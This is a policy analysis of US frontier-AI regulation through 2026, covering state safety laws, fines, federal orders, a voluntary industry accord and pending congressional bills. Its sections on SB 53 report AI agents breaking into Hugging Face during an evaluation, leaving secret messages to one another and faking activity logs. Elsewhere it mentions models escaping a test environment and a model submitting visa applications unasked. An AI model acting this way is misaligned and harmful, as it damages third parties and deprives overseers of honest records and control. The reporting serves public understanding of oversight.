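New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The original allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it substantially (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and delayed the law's effective date from March 2026, 90 days after Hochul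 signed the original, to January 2027.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, including in its definitions. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can add reporting requirements by regulation, without new legislation.

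New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement that names their owners. A privately held company must list everyone who has held a stake of 5% or more in the past five years, including current owners. A publicly traded company need only list owners of 50% or more. The law's text is unclear on whether that includes a founder with most of the votes but a minority of the shares.

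Illinois went further on verification with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to hire an independent auditor every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor must have suitable experience and get access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). State disclosure and whistleblower duties start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The table lists the reporting deadlines and fines given by Illinois Senate Republicans (2026).

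| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Incident report due | 72 hours | 15 days (24 hours if lives are at imminent risk) | 72 hours (24 hours) | 72 hours (24 hours) |
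| Independent audits | From January 2026 | None | None | From January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. That is true of audits, which would have begun in January 2026 and will now begin in January 2028, in a different state. At METR's recent doubling time, AI time horizons double six or seven times in two years. The veto of SB 1047 did not delay fines. The bill's penalties would have applied to violations from January 2026, and SB 53 took effect that same month with weaker penalties.

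### A fine of $1 million

The smallest company that New York's main duties cover has just over $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum first fine of $1 million is about 0.2% of that revenue, and the maximum repeat fine of $3 million is about 0.6%. The EU's maximum for a company of that size is €15 million, or slightly more than 3%. The EU's cap rises with turnover for larger companies, but New York's does not, so a first fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue is at most 0.005% of its annual revenue.

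The abandoned versions set much higher fines. New York's original maximum for a first offence would have been 2% of that smallest company's revenue. Under SB 1047, a violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in compute could have brought a $100 million fine.

The smaller fines could still have some effect. SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalise a developer for missing a report or breaking its own framework even if nobody is hurt, which SB 1047's main fines did not. The fines also apply per violation, so several failures around one release could add up, and a lawsuit by a state attorney general would presumably worry customers and investors more than the fine. Still, a $1 million fine will not change a company's decision if releasing a model a month early is worth tens of millions of dollars to it.

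### Training, release and weights

None of the three laws gives an official the power to approve or refuse a model. California's SB 53 puts no condition on starting a training run. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model, but no regulator has to read the report first.

New York requires large developers to register. Its text looks stricter because it forbids them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but a developer can continue once it files the form and pays its share of the office's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, about $365,000 a year. Illinois requires a similar filing, and its auditors will check compliance, but much of what a developer must comply with is a framework it wrote itself.

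SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights requires the same report, on the same day, as any other release. A company that published the weights of a model with certain capabilities after promising in its framework never to do so would be breaking the law, but the maximum fine would be $1 million and the copies would still be in circulation. SB 1047 could have prevented such a publication if the risk was unreasonable, but it too could have done little afterwards, because its shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled.

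### SB 53 in its first year

In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the watchdog group the Midas Project made the first well-publicised accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that the model had reached that level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release. This was a campaign group's allegation, not a finding by the attorney general. The legal argument depends on the wording of OpenAI's own framework, so critics could not have made it against a company with a vaguer one.

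OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that summer, which was a harder test of California's SB 53. The agents were running with their usual safeguards off and looking for the answers to an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the evaluation. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting.

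All three states define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, at a minimum bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and the incident demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that each of these conditions was open to dispute and that the last was the hardest to meet. They also point out that the requirement is circular, because officials need a report to find out whether an incident involved deception, but the developer has to report only if it did.

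The evidence of deception grew stronger after Snow spoke. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local reported that around 700 agents had joined the attack. Faking logs looks very much like a deceptive technique against a developer's monitoring, but the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

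Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He is probably right about the reporting duty. It covered both critical failures of technical controls and autonomous action by a model without a user's request, and it did not require deception or injury. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made a similar argument. The bill's ban on risky use would not have helped, because it exempted reasonable evaluation of a model.

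Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

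Meanwhile, OpenAI itself largely determined the limits on its next model. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work on it until stronger security controls were in place. SB 53 may have contributed to the pause, since OpenAI could have been fined for ignoring its own framework. But the company chose the threshold and judged when the new controls were good enough.

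### Regulating companies or models

The state laws use a compute threshold to identify frontier models but put most of their duties on companies with large revenues. The case for regulating the company is that many of the risks arise before a model is on sale. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was built on an unreleased model, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Security, monitoring and the authority to stop a test also belong to the organisation and carry over from one model to the next. A company can tell from last year's accounts whether a revenue test covers it, and new training techniques don't make that test obsolete. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandated transparency on the related ground that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

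The objection to revenue thresholds is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, regardless of what its developer earns. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53's findings, which state that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that further legislation may then be needed. In addition, once a company has published a model's weights, its internal practices no longer control how others use the model.

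Regulating the company also makes its internal governance more important. SB 53 requires companies to share employees' warnings with their directors every quarter, but it doesn't specify who the directors must be or whether they can overrule a founder. Whether a warning stops a release could therefore depend on how the company is governed.

### The patchwork objection and federal preemption

So far, the three states' laws are closer to a single national standard than to the fifty different sets of rules that critics of state laws usually warn about. A developer that reports within 72 hours and hires an auditor can satisfy all three, so the laws don't conflict in the strict sense that obeying one means breaking another. Levi and colleagues describe SB 315 as adding to an emerging patchwork, but Davis Wright Tremaine, writing about the same law in the same month, considers the three laws substantially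 harmonised and effectively a national standard. Developers still have to duplicate work, and the states may interpret the same words differently or amend their laws separately. Another objection is that it is undemocratic for California's voters to set policy for the whole country. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that regulation would be better at the federal level.

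Opponents of state AI laws have tried to get Congress to override them before it passes federal rules. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that December. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December that sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and, as IAPP notes, cuts to federal broadband funding.

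An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law the following July. By early December 2026, SB 53 was still in force, the other two laws were weeks from taking effect, and Congress had not overridden any of them. Congress could still do so quickly. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a single clause in a federal statute could release developers from duties that already bind them, even if Congress did not replace those duties.

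## The United States federal government: voluntary agreements and bills not yet passed

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no statute written for frontier models. Federal policy consisted of an executive order on voluntary testing, an accord that six companies signed, and instructions and deadlines from a new White House task force. None of these penalizes a company for ignoring it. But in June the Commerce Department used export controls, which do carry penalties, and Anthropic took two models offline within hours. Companies have since had to consider what might happen if they refuse a formally voluntary request.

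### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, in April. The order told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of such models before release, which works as follows:

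1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
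4. The developer and the government choose together which trusted partners get the model early.

The order caps access at 30 days, down from 90 in a draft, but imposes no waiting period. A developer can offer two days of access, or none, and stay within the order's terms. The access period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at cyberattacks would not qualify for this review.

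The executive order binds federal agencies and sets them many deadlines, but it places no duty on developers, so a company that declines a review breaks no rule. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Under the closing provisions, the order also creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government, so a company can't rely on it to sue officials who hold up a release.

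The agencies had 60 days to design the framework for these reviews. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore can't check what a model has to pass, how long reviews take or whether officials treat rival companies alike.

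### Two releases in June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government intervened in a way the order did not provide for. Five Democratic senators described the events in a letter of 4 August, which appears in the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including that of foreign employees inside the United States. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern. The senators write that the concern later turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

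Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It then negotiated with the department in private. A group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls completely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

This measure was binding. It applied at once, a government department could enforce it, and breaches of export control law can bring civil and criminal penalties. It came about two months after the Mythos announcement, far sooner than any new statute could have, because the department used a power Congress had already given it.

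Export controls restrict what foreigners can use, however, and this order became a complete shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones. A company that verified nationality could have kept serving Americans. The directive also covered foreign employees, so it affected a laboratory's internal use of its own models, which most AI rules barely address.

Two weeks later, OpenAI limited a release at the government's request, though no order required it to. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but instead gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it shared with officials. The Center for American Progress quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling this "bad news" and promising to make the model generally available as fast as possible. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a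 broad launch.

Government review has delayed at least one public release by at least 12 days. OpenAI agreed to the delay more than a month before the administration reportedly finished the framework for such reviews, so the case is better evidence of informal pressure than of how the finished procedure works.

### Is it approval in effect?

Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a Senate proposal to require approval for each advanced model would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, goes further and calls the current system a licensing regime that is voluntary "in name only".

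Section 3(c) of the order, which appears to contradict them, limits only what officials can claim the section itself authorises. A later clause expressly preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. The government could therefore disclaim any licensing scheme on 2 June and shut down access to two models on 12 June without breaching the order.

The GPT-5.6 launch also supports the view that the government was in effect approving releases. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two leading models for an undisclosed reason. A sensible board in that position would treat the government's consent as necessary.

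This arrangement is still very different from a licence. A licensing law would make a company wait for an official's approval before releasing a model, however slow the agency was. At present, a company may release a model unless an official intervenes, so if the agency is slow, the release goes ahead. To intervene, the administration has to know that a model is coming, decide that it is dangerous and find a legal power that fits. If the model is closed, the administration can find that power after the release, as it did with Fable 5, but an export order cannot recover weights that a company has already published.

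"Approval in effect" fairly describes OpenAI's position in the summer of 2026, but it is a less reliable guide to what would happen to a company that didn't volunteer its plans, or to one on better terms with the White House. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it worries about the lack of published criteria or a clear route to court. It points out that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had tried to designate a supply-chain risk, and that officials could in theory give one political party early access to a model and refuse it to the other.

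A company's managers therefore have to weigh a threat they can't estimate when they make internal governance decisions. They might become more cautious about dangerous capabilities, but they might also build relationships with officials, which would not improve safety.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for the most advanced AI. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies made four commitments: an internal team to monitor model safety, an external auditor, technical safety controls, and a review of compliance by an independent committee of the board. The accord gave no dates for these commitments.

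*Trump’s AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Its pledges are voluntary. The accord lacks both an authority with the power to enforce it and a penalty for violations, which a binding rule would need.

It could still gain some legal force indirectly. One of the officials overseeing it chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a company advertised that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had, the commission might well have a case. But a first deception case usually ends in an order to stop, with fines only if the company breaks that order, so this route would be slow. It would also punish only false statements about safety, so a company could avoid liability by announcing that it had changed its mind.

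The accord rightly has a separate group of directors judge compliance, which the state laws mostly don't address. California's SB 53 sends employees' warnings to a company's directors but doesn't give a separate group of them that job. How much difference such a committee makes depends on who chooses it. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds enough votes to elect or remove any director, so an independent committee there has to keep the confidence of the person whose decisions it reviews.

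### The visa applications and the reporting directive

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence.

Its first action, in mid-October, was to tell AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traced the directive to an incident at Anthropic in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model the company was testing submitted visa applications. The incident seems to have hurt nobody, but the administration evidently wanted to hear about such things sooner.

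The federal directive covers more than the state laws do. For example, it clearly covers a stray visa application, which would probably fall outside the states' shared definition of a critical safety incident.

It is much weaker on consequences. Stan reported that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not put up with late reports, poor fixes or "a failure to take responsibility", but the warning included no statute that requires a report and no penalty for failing to send one. Under California's law, a large developer that misses the deadline for reporting an incident the law covers can be fined up to $1 million.

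Some federal law does bind companies whose AI agents act in unintended ways. Executive Order 14409 directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers, under decades-old criminal statutes that carry prison terms. But the main federal hacking law generally requires intentional access, which is hard to prove against a company when its agent broke into something nobody told it to attack. Most of the incidents that worry the task force are of this kind.

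The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. The charter gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. According to Stan's October report, Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The president's science advisers will write a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. According to the White House account of the meeting, the members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

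### The December deadlines

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the September commitments. The first two columns of the table follow the White House statement as Stan reports it, and the third lists what the statement does not specify.

| Deadline | Commitment | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size, and whether it can stop a release |
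| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Which auditor, and what the auditor may see |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which controls, and by when |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How demanding the standards are |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of directors meet and check compliance | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

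The companies are due to have auditors early, 93 days after signing the accord and a year before the audit duty in Illinois begins. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and that the wording doesn't guarantee them the access that Illinois law will. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a friendly firm for a narrow piece of work.

Public deadlines make failure visible. In January, journalists will be able to ask six companies who their auditors are, and a company without an answer will be embarrassed in front of its customers and a White House that has already shut down one company's models. That pressure may be enough to get auditors hired, but it gives them no authority over a release, because the commitments don't require a company to wait for their conclusions or act on them.

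### Congress from June to September

Congress worked on AI legislation in 2026 but passed none. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported the same day that the White House had been sceptical of imposing strict requirements on companies.

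In July the same two members produced the FRONTIER Act, which covered AI development as well as deployment. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The office's summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation *per day* for breaking the transparency and reporting rules. A company that withheld a required report for a month could owe about $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court counted the missing report as one violation.

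The July bill sorted developers into tiers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo an annual independent audit and register. A further tier covered the largest developers. The spending test improves on the state laws, which exempt a laboratory from their main duties until its annual revenue passes $500 million, but a heavily funded laboratory with no product to sell would still escape the audit because it would lack the required revenue.

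The July bill would still override some state law, but only for three specific functions, according to the post. It would also give the government an emergency power over dangerous models.

On 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require maintaining a way to slow, suspend or shut down the most advanced systems and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). California's vetoed SB 1047 had included a similar shutdown requirement two years earlier.

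By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would require advanced developers to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits.

In the Senate, John Thune, the majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Under the terms then under discussion, developers would owe a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests and had published no text. In the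 same month, senators blocked another bill that would have provided for 45 days of government access to models.

### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

Members of Congress put forward stronger proposals after the November midterm elections. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The draft text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

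| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backers | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a release depends on | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government approval beforehand | Government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a model |
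| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government a clear statutory power to stop a release, which no state law or voluntary agreement does. They differ in how much they would let the company decide. Under MONITOR, a board that wanted to release a model early would first have to persuade an official, whereas under FRONTIER the board could release it unless the government intervened. The company would also still have considerable say under FRONTIER over what counts as safe enough.

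An independent testing organisation can grow faster than a government office and pay salaries that attract specialists, but if developers choose and pay it, it has a reason to please them. In the July version of FRONTIER, a federal official would have licensed these organisations, which would have reduced that problem but not removed it. Embedded government staff don't depend on the company for their income, but the government has to find enough of them. The European AI Office began enforcement with an evaluation unit of 36.

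The SAFE AI draft is also the only one of the three that would address the pacing problem by letting an agency slow AI development, whereas most legislation tries to make the law catch up. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs to development. It could also require a specified level of meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Some developers have said they would welcome being slowed down if their rivals slowed as well.

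A limit on inputs looks much easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities. An agency could bar a company from more than doubling its training compute in a year, then check compliance by counting chips and measuring electricity use. To enforce a limit on capability growth, it would need a trusted measure of capability, and even METR's time horizons could plausibly have a systematic error of more than a factor of two. But a limit on compute alone would miss gains from better algorithms, which automated research might well accelerate.

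The draft would also hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face, for example, could then seek damages for a break-in like the one it suffered from OpenAI's agents without showing that OpenAI intended it.

### When the duties would begin

Most of the SAFE AI draft would take effect 18 months after enactment, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it unchanged and the president signed it on 1 July 2027, the Secretary could halt a dangerous model that summer, but most of the other duties would not begin until 1 January 2029.

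That is about 25 months after the draft came out. In that time, AI time horizons would grow roughly 120-fold if METR's recent trend continued, or about 12-fold at the older, slower rate. The date would also be a little over six years after ChatGPT's release, compared with 44 months from that release to the start of the Commission's power to fine developers in Europe.

Enactment by mid-2027 is optimistic. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs and get it through both chambers within six months. The EU passed its Digital Omnibus in about eight months, but that law mostly postponed duties, whereas these bills would create them. If enactment slipped to mid-2028, most duties would begin around the end of 2029.

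The emergency power would make the wait less dangerous, but the Secretary needs evidence before halting a model. If the provisions on embedded evaluators are among those that start late, the government would have the power to halt any frontier model for those 18 months but no new right to examine one. Its evidence would have to come from voluntary reviews, incident reports to the states and whatever companies chose to disclose.

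Hashim and colleagues call 18 months a very long wait given the pace of AI. A shorter wait can also cause problems, as in Europe, where the start date for the high-risk rules approached before anyone had finished the technical standards. Congress could avoid some of the trouble by having duties that need no new standards, such as incident reporting and access for evaluators, take effect on the day the law passes.

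### What passage would require

Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027, which should mean more hearings on these bills and a better chance of a vote, but they won't have enough votes to make law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, and overriding a veto by President Trump takes two-thirds of each chamber. Any statute before January 2029 therefore needs either his signature or votes from many Republicans.

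There are some signs of Republican interest. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy explained her support by saying companies should show "they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use. Moran, who co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, has argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards if it wants to win in 2028. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte. These are only a handful of members, and the White House would have to accept stricter requirements than it was willing to consider in June.

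Whether federal law should override state law will probably be the hardest question to settle. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and the July bill would have done so for three functions, while the three newest proposals leave stronger state laws in force. Hashim and colleagues consider that a remarkable shift. But the Senate negotiators still wanted to override state laws in September, and preemption is the obvious concession to offer Republicans in exchange for a power to block models.

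If the federal law in such a bargain cancelled the state laws on enactment but its own duties began 18 months later, developers would have fewer binding duties from mid-2027 to the end of 2028 than they have now. Congress could prevent this with a clause that keeps each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.

Developers are also trying to influence the text of federal bills. In October Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. Hashim was writing as a critic of the company, but a statute can reduce the government's power, for example by replacing a broad emergency authority with a slow procedure, and even a company with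 a public mission has commercial reasons to prefer that.

### Agreements or statutes

The administration's main argument for agreements is that regulation would slow American companies. Executive Order 14409 credits the country's lead in AI to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and proposes to improve security by working with the industry.

Speed is the better argument for voluntary agreements, and the pacing problem supports it. The administration went from an accord to dated commitments in about two months and can revise them at its next meeting with the companies, whereas the duties in the SAFE AI draft are at least two years away. Gary Marchant makes the same case for soft law. His most successful examples relied on indirect enforcement, which the memory of June's export controls may provide here.

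Critics reply that companies can't be trusted to set their own limits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September with organisations as different as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. They called recent voluntary commitments a step forward but said these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They sent the letter two weeks before the accord, and the six companies have since promised, under the December deadlines, to hire auditors, which partly meets the request for audits.

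Gillibrand and her colleagues object for a different reason. They worry that unpredictable, case-by-case restrictions will push customers towards Chinese models that seem cheaper and more dependable. If they are right, the administration's informal approach harms the industry it is meant to protect, and a company might reasonably prefer a strict law with published criteria to a lenient policy under which the administration can remove its best product in an afternoon.

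The two positions differ mainly over what happens when a company refuses, and less over speed. An agreement can put an auditor in place within three months if the company is willing. If it isn't, the administration has to find another way to pressure it, and the one it used in June depended on Anthropic's inability to tell where its users came from. An agreement also covers only the companies that sign it. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories, so the December deadlines don't apply to them.

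## Binding rules that came slowly and binding rules that came fast

Governments have sometimes made binding rules for a new technology in under a year. China's rules for generative AI took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, and Congress put American nuclear technology under government ownership within a year of Hiroshima. But federal safety standards for cars began 59 years after Ford launched the Model T. The table shows how long binding rules took in six cases, each measured from an early and a late starting point.

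| Rule | Took effect | Delay from an early start | Delay from a late start |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car safety standards | January 1968 | 59 years (Model T, 1908) | 26 months (Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, November 1965) |
| US guidelines on recombinant DNA | June 1976 | 3 years (first gene transfers into bacteria, 1973) | 16 months (Asilomar conference, February 1975) |
| US Atomic Energy Act | August 1946 (signed) | Nearly 8 years (discovery of fission, December 1938) | 12 months (Hiroshima, August 1945) |
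| China's generative AI measures | August 2023 | 38 months (GPT-3, June 2020) | 8½ months (ChatGPT, November 2022) |
| EU ban on nudification apps | December 2026 | 7½ years (the DeepNude app, June 2019) | 11 months (Grok scandal, January 2026) |
| US rule on remote access to chips | November 2026 | 4 years (first controls on AI chips, October 2022) | Under two weeks (resignation of Nvidia's chief executive) |

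In all six cases, most of the delay came before the later event. It usually took years for something to persuade governments to act, but they then moved fairly quickly. *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation* (2019), a historical study of money, windmills and data storage, similarly concludes that social changes may matter more to regulators than technical ones. ChatGPT was a smaller technical advance than GPT-3, but millions of people used it, whereas few people outside the field noticed GPT-3.

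Warnings alone have often failed to persuade governments. The first credible warning about asbestos came in 1898, according to the European Environment Agency, but the EU did not adopt a general ban until 1999. The agency's case studies of hazardous technologies in *Late lessons from early warnings* share some features, including a few people making key decisions for many and a lack of institutions that could respond to early warnings.

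### Cars and recombinant DNA

American states licensed drivers and set speed limits from the early twentieth century, but for decades no federal agency could tell manufacturers how to build cars for the public. Courts filled part of the gap. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that a carmaker could be liable to a driver hurt when a defective wheel collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. But in 1966, when about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, a federal appeals court held in *Evans v. General Motors* that a manufacturer had no duty to design a car that protected people in a crash.

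The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. Manufacturers certify their own compliance and need no approval before they sell a model. By the time the standards took effect, Americans had more than 90 million vehicles and had built suburbs and motorways around them, which no safety law could reverse. But cars wear out, so the standards for new ones gradually reached most of the fleet. Deaths per mile have since fallen by roughly three-quarters, partly because of better roads and medical care. A late rule can still do a lot of good where people regularly replace the technology, as they do with AI models that a company runs on its own servers.

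Recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, got rules much sooner. In July 1974, scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. The following February, researchers meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines in June 1976.

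The NIH could act quickly because it paid for much of the research and could withdraw a laboratory's grant. For the same reason, its guidelines bound only the people who took its money. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, had started that April with private investment and was free to ignore the guidelines. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered industry, but passed none, and companies largely followed the guidelines voluntarily.

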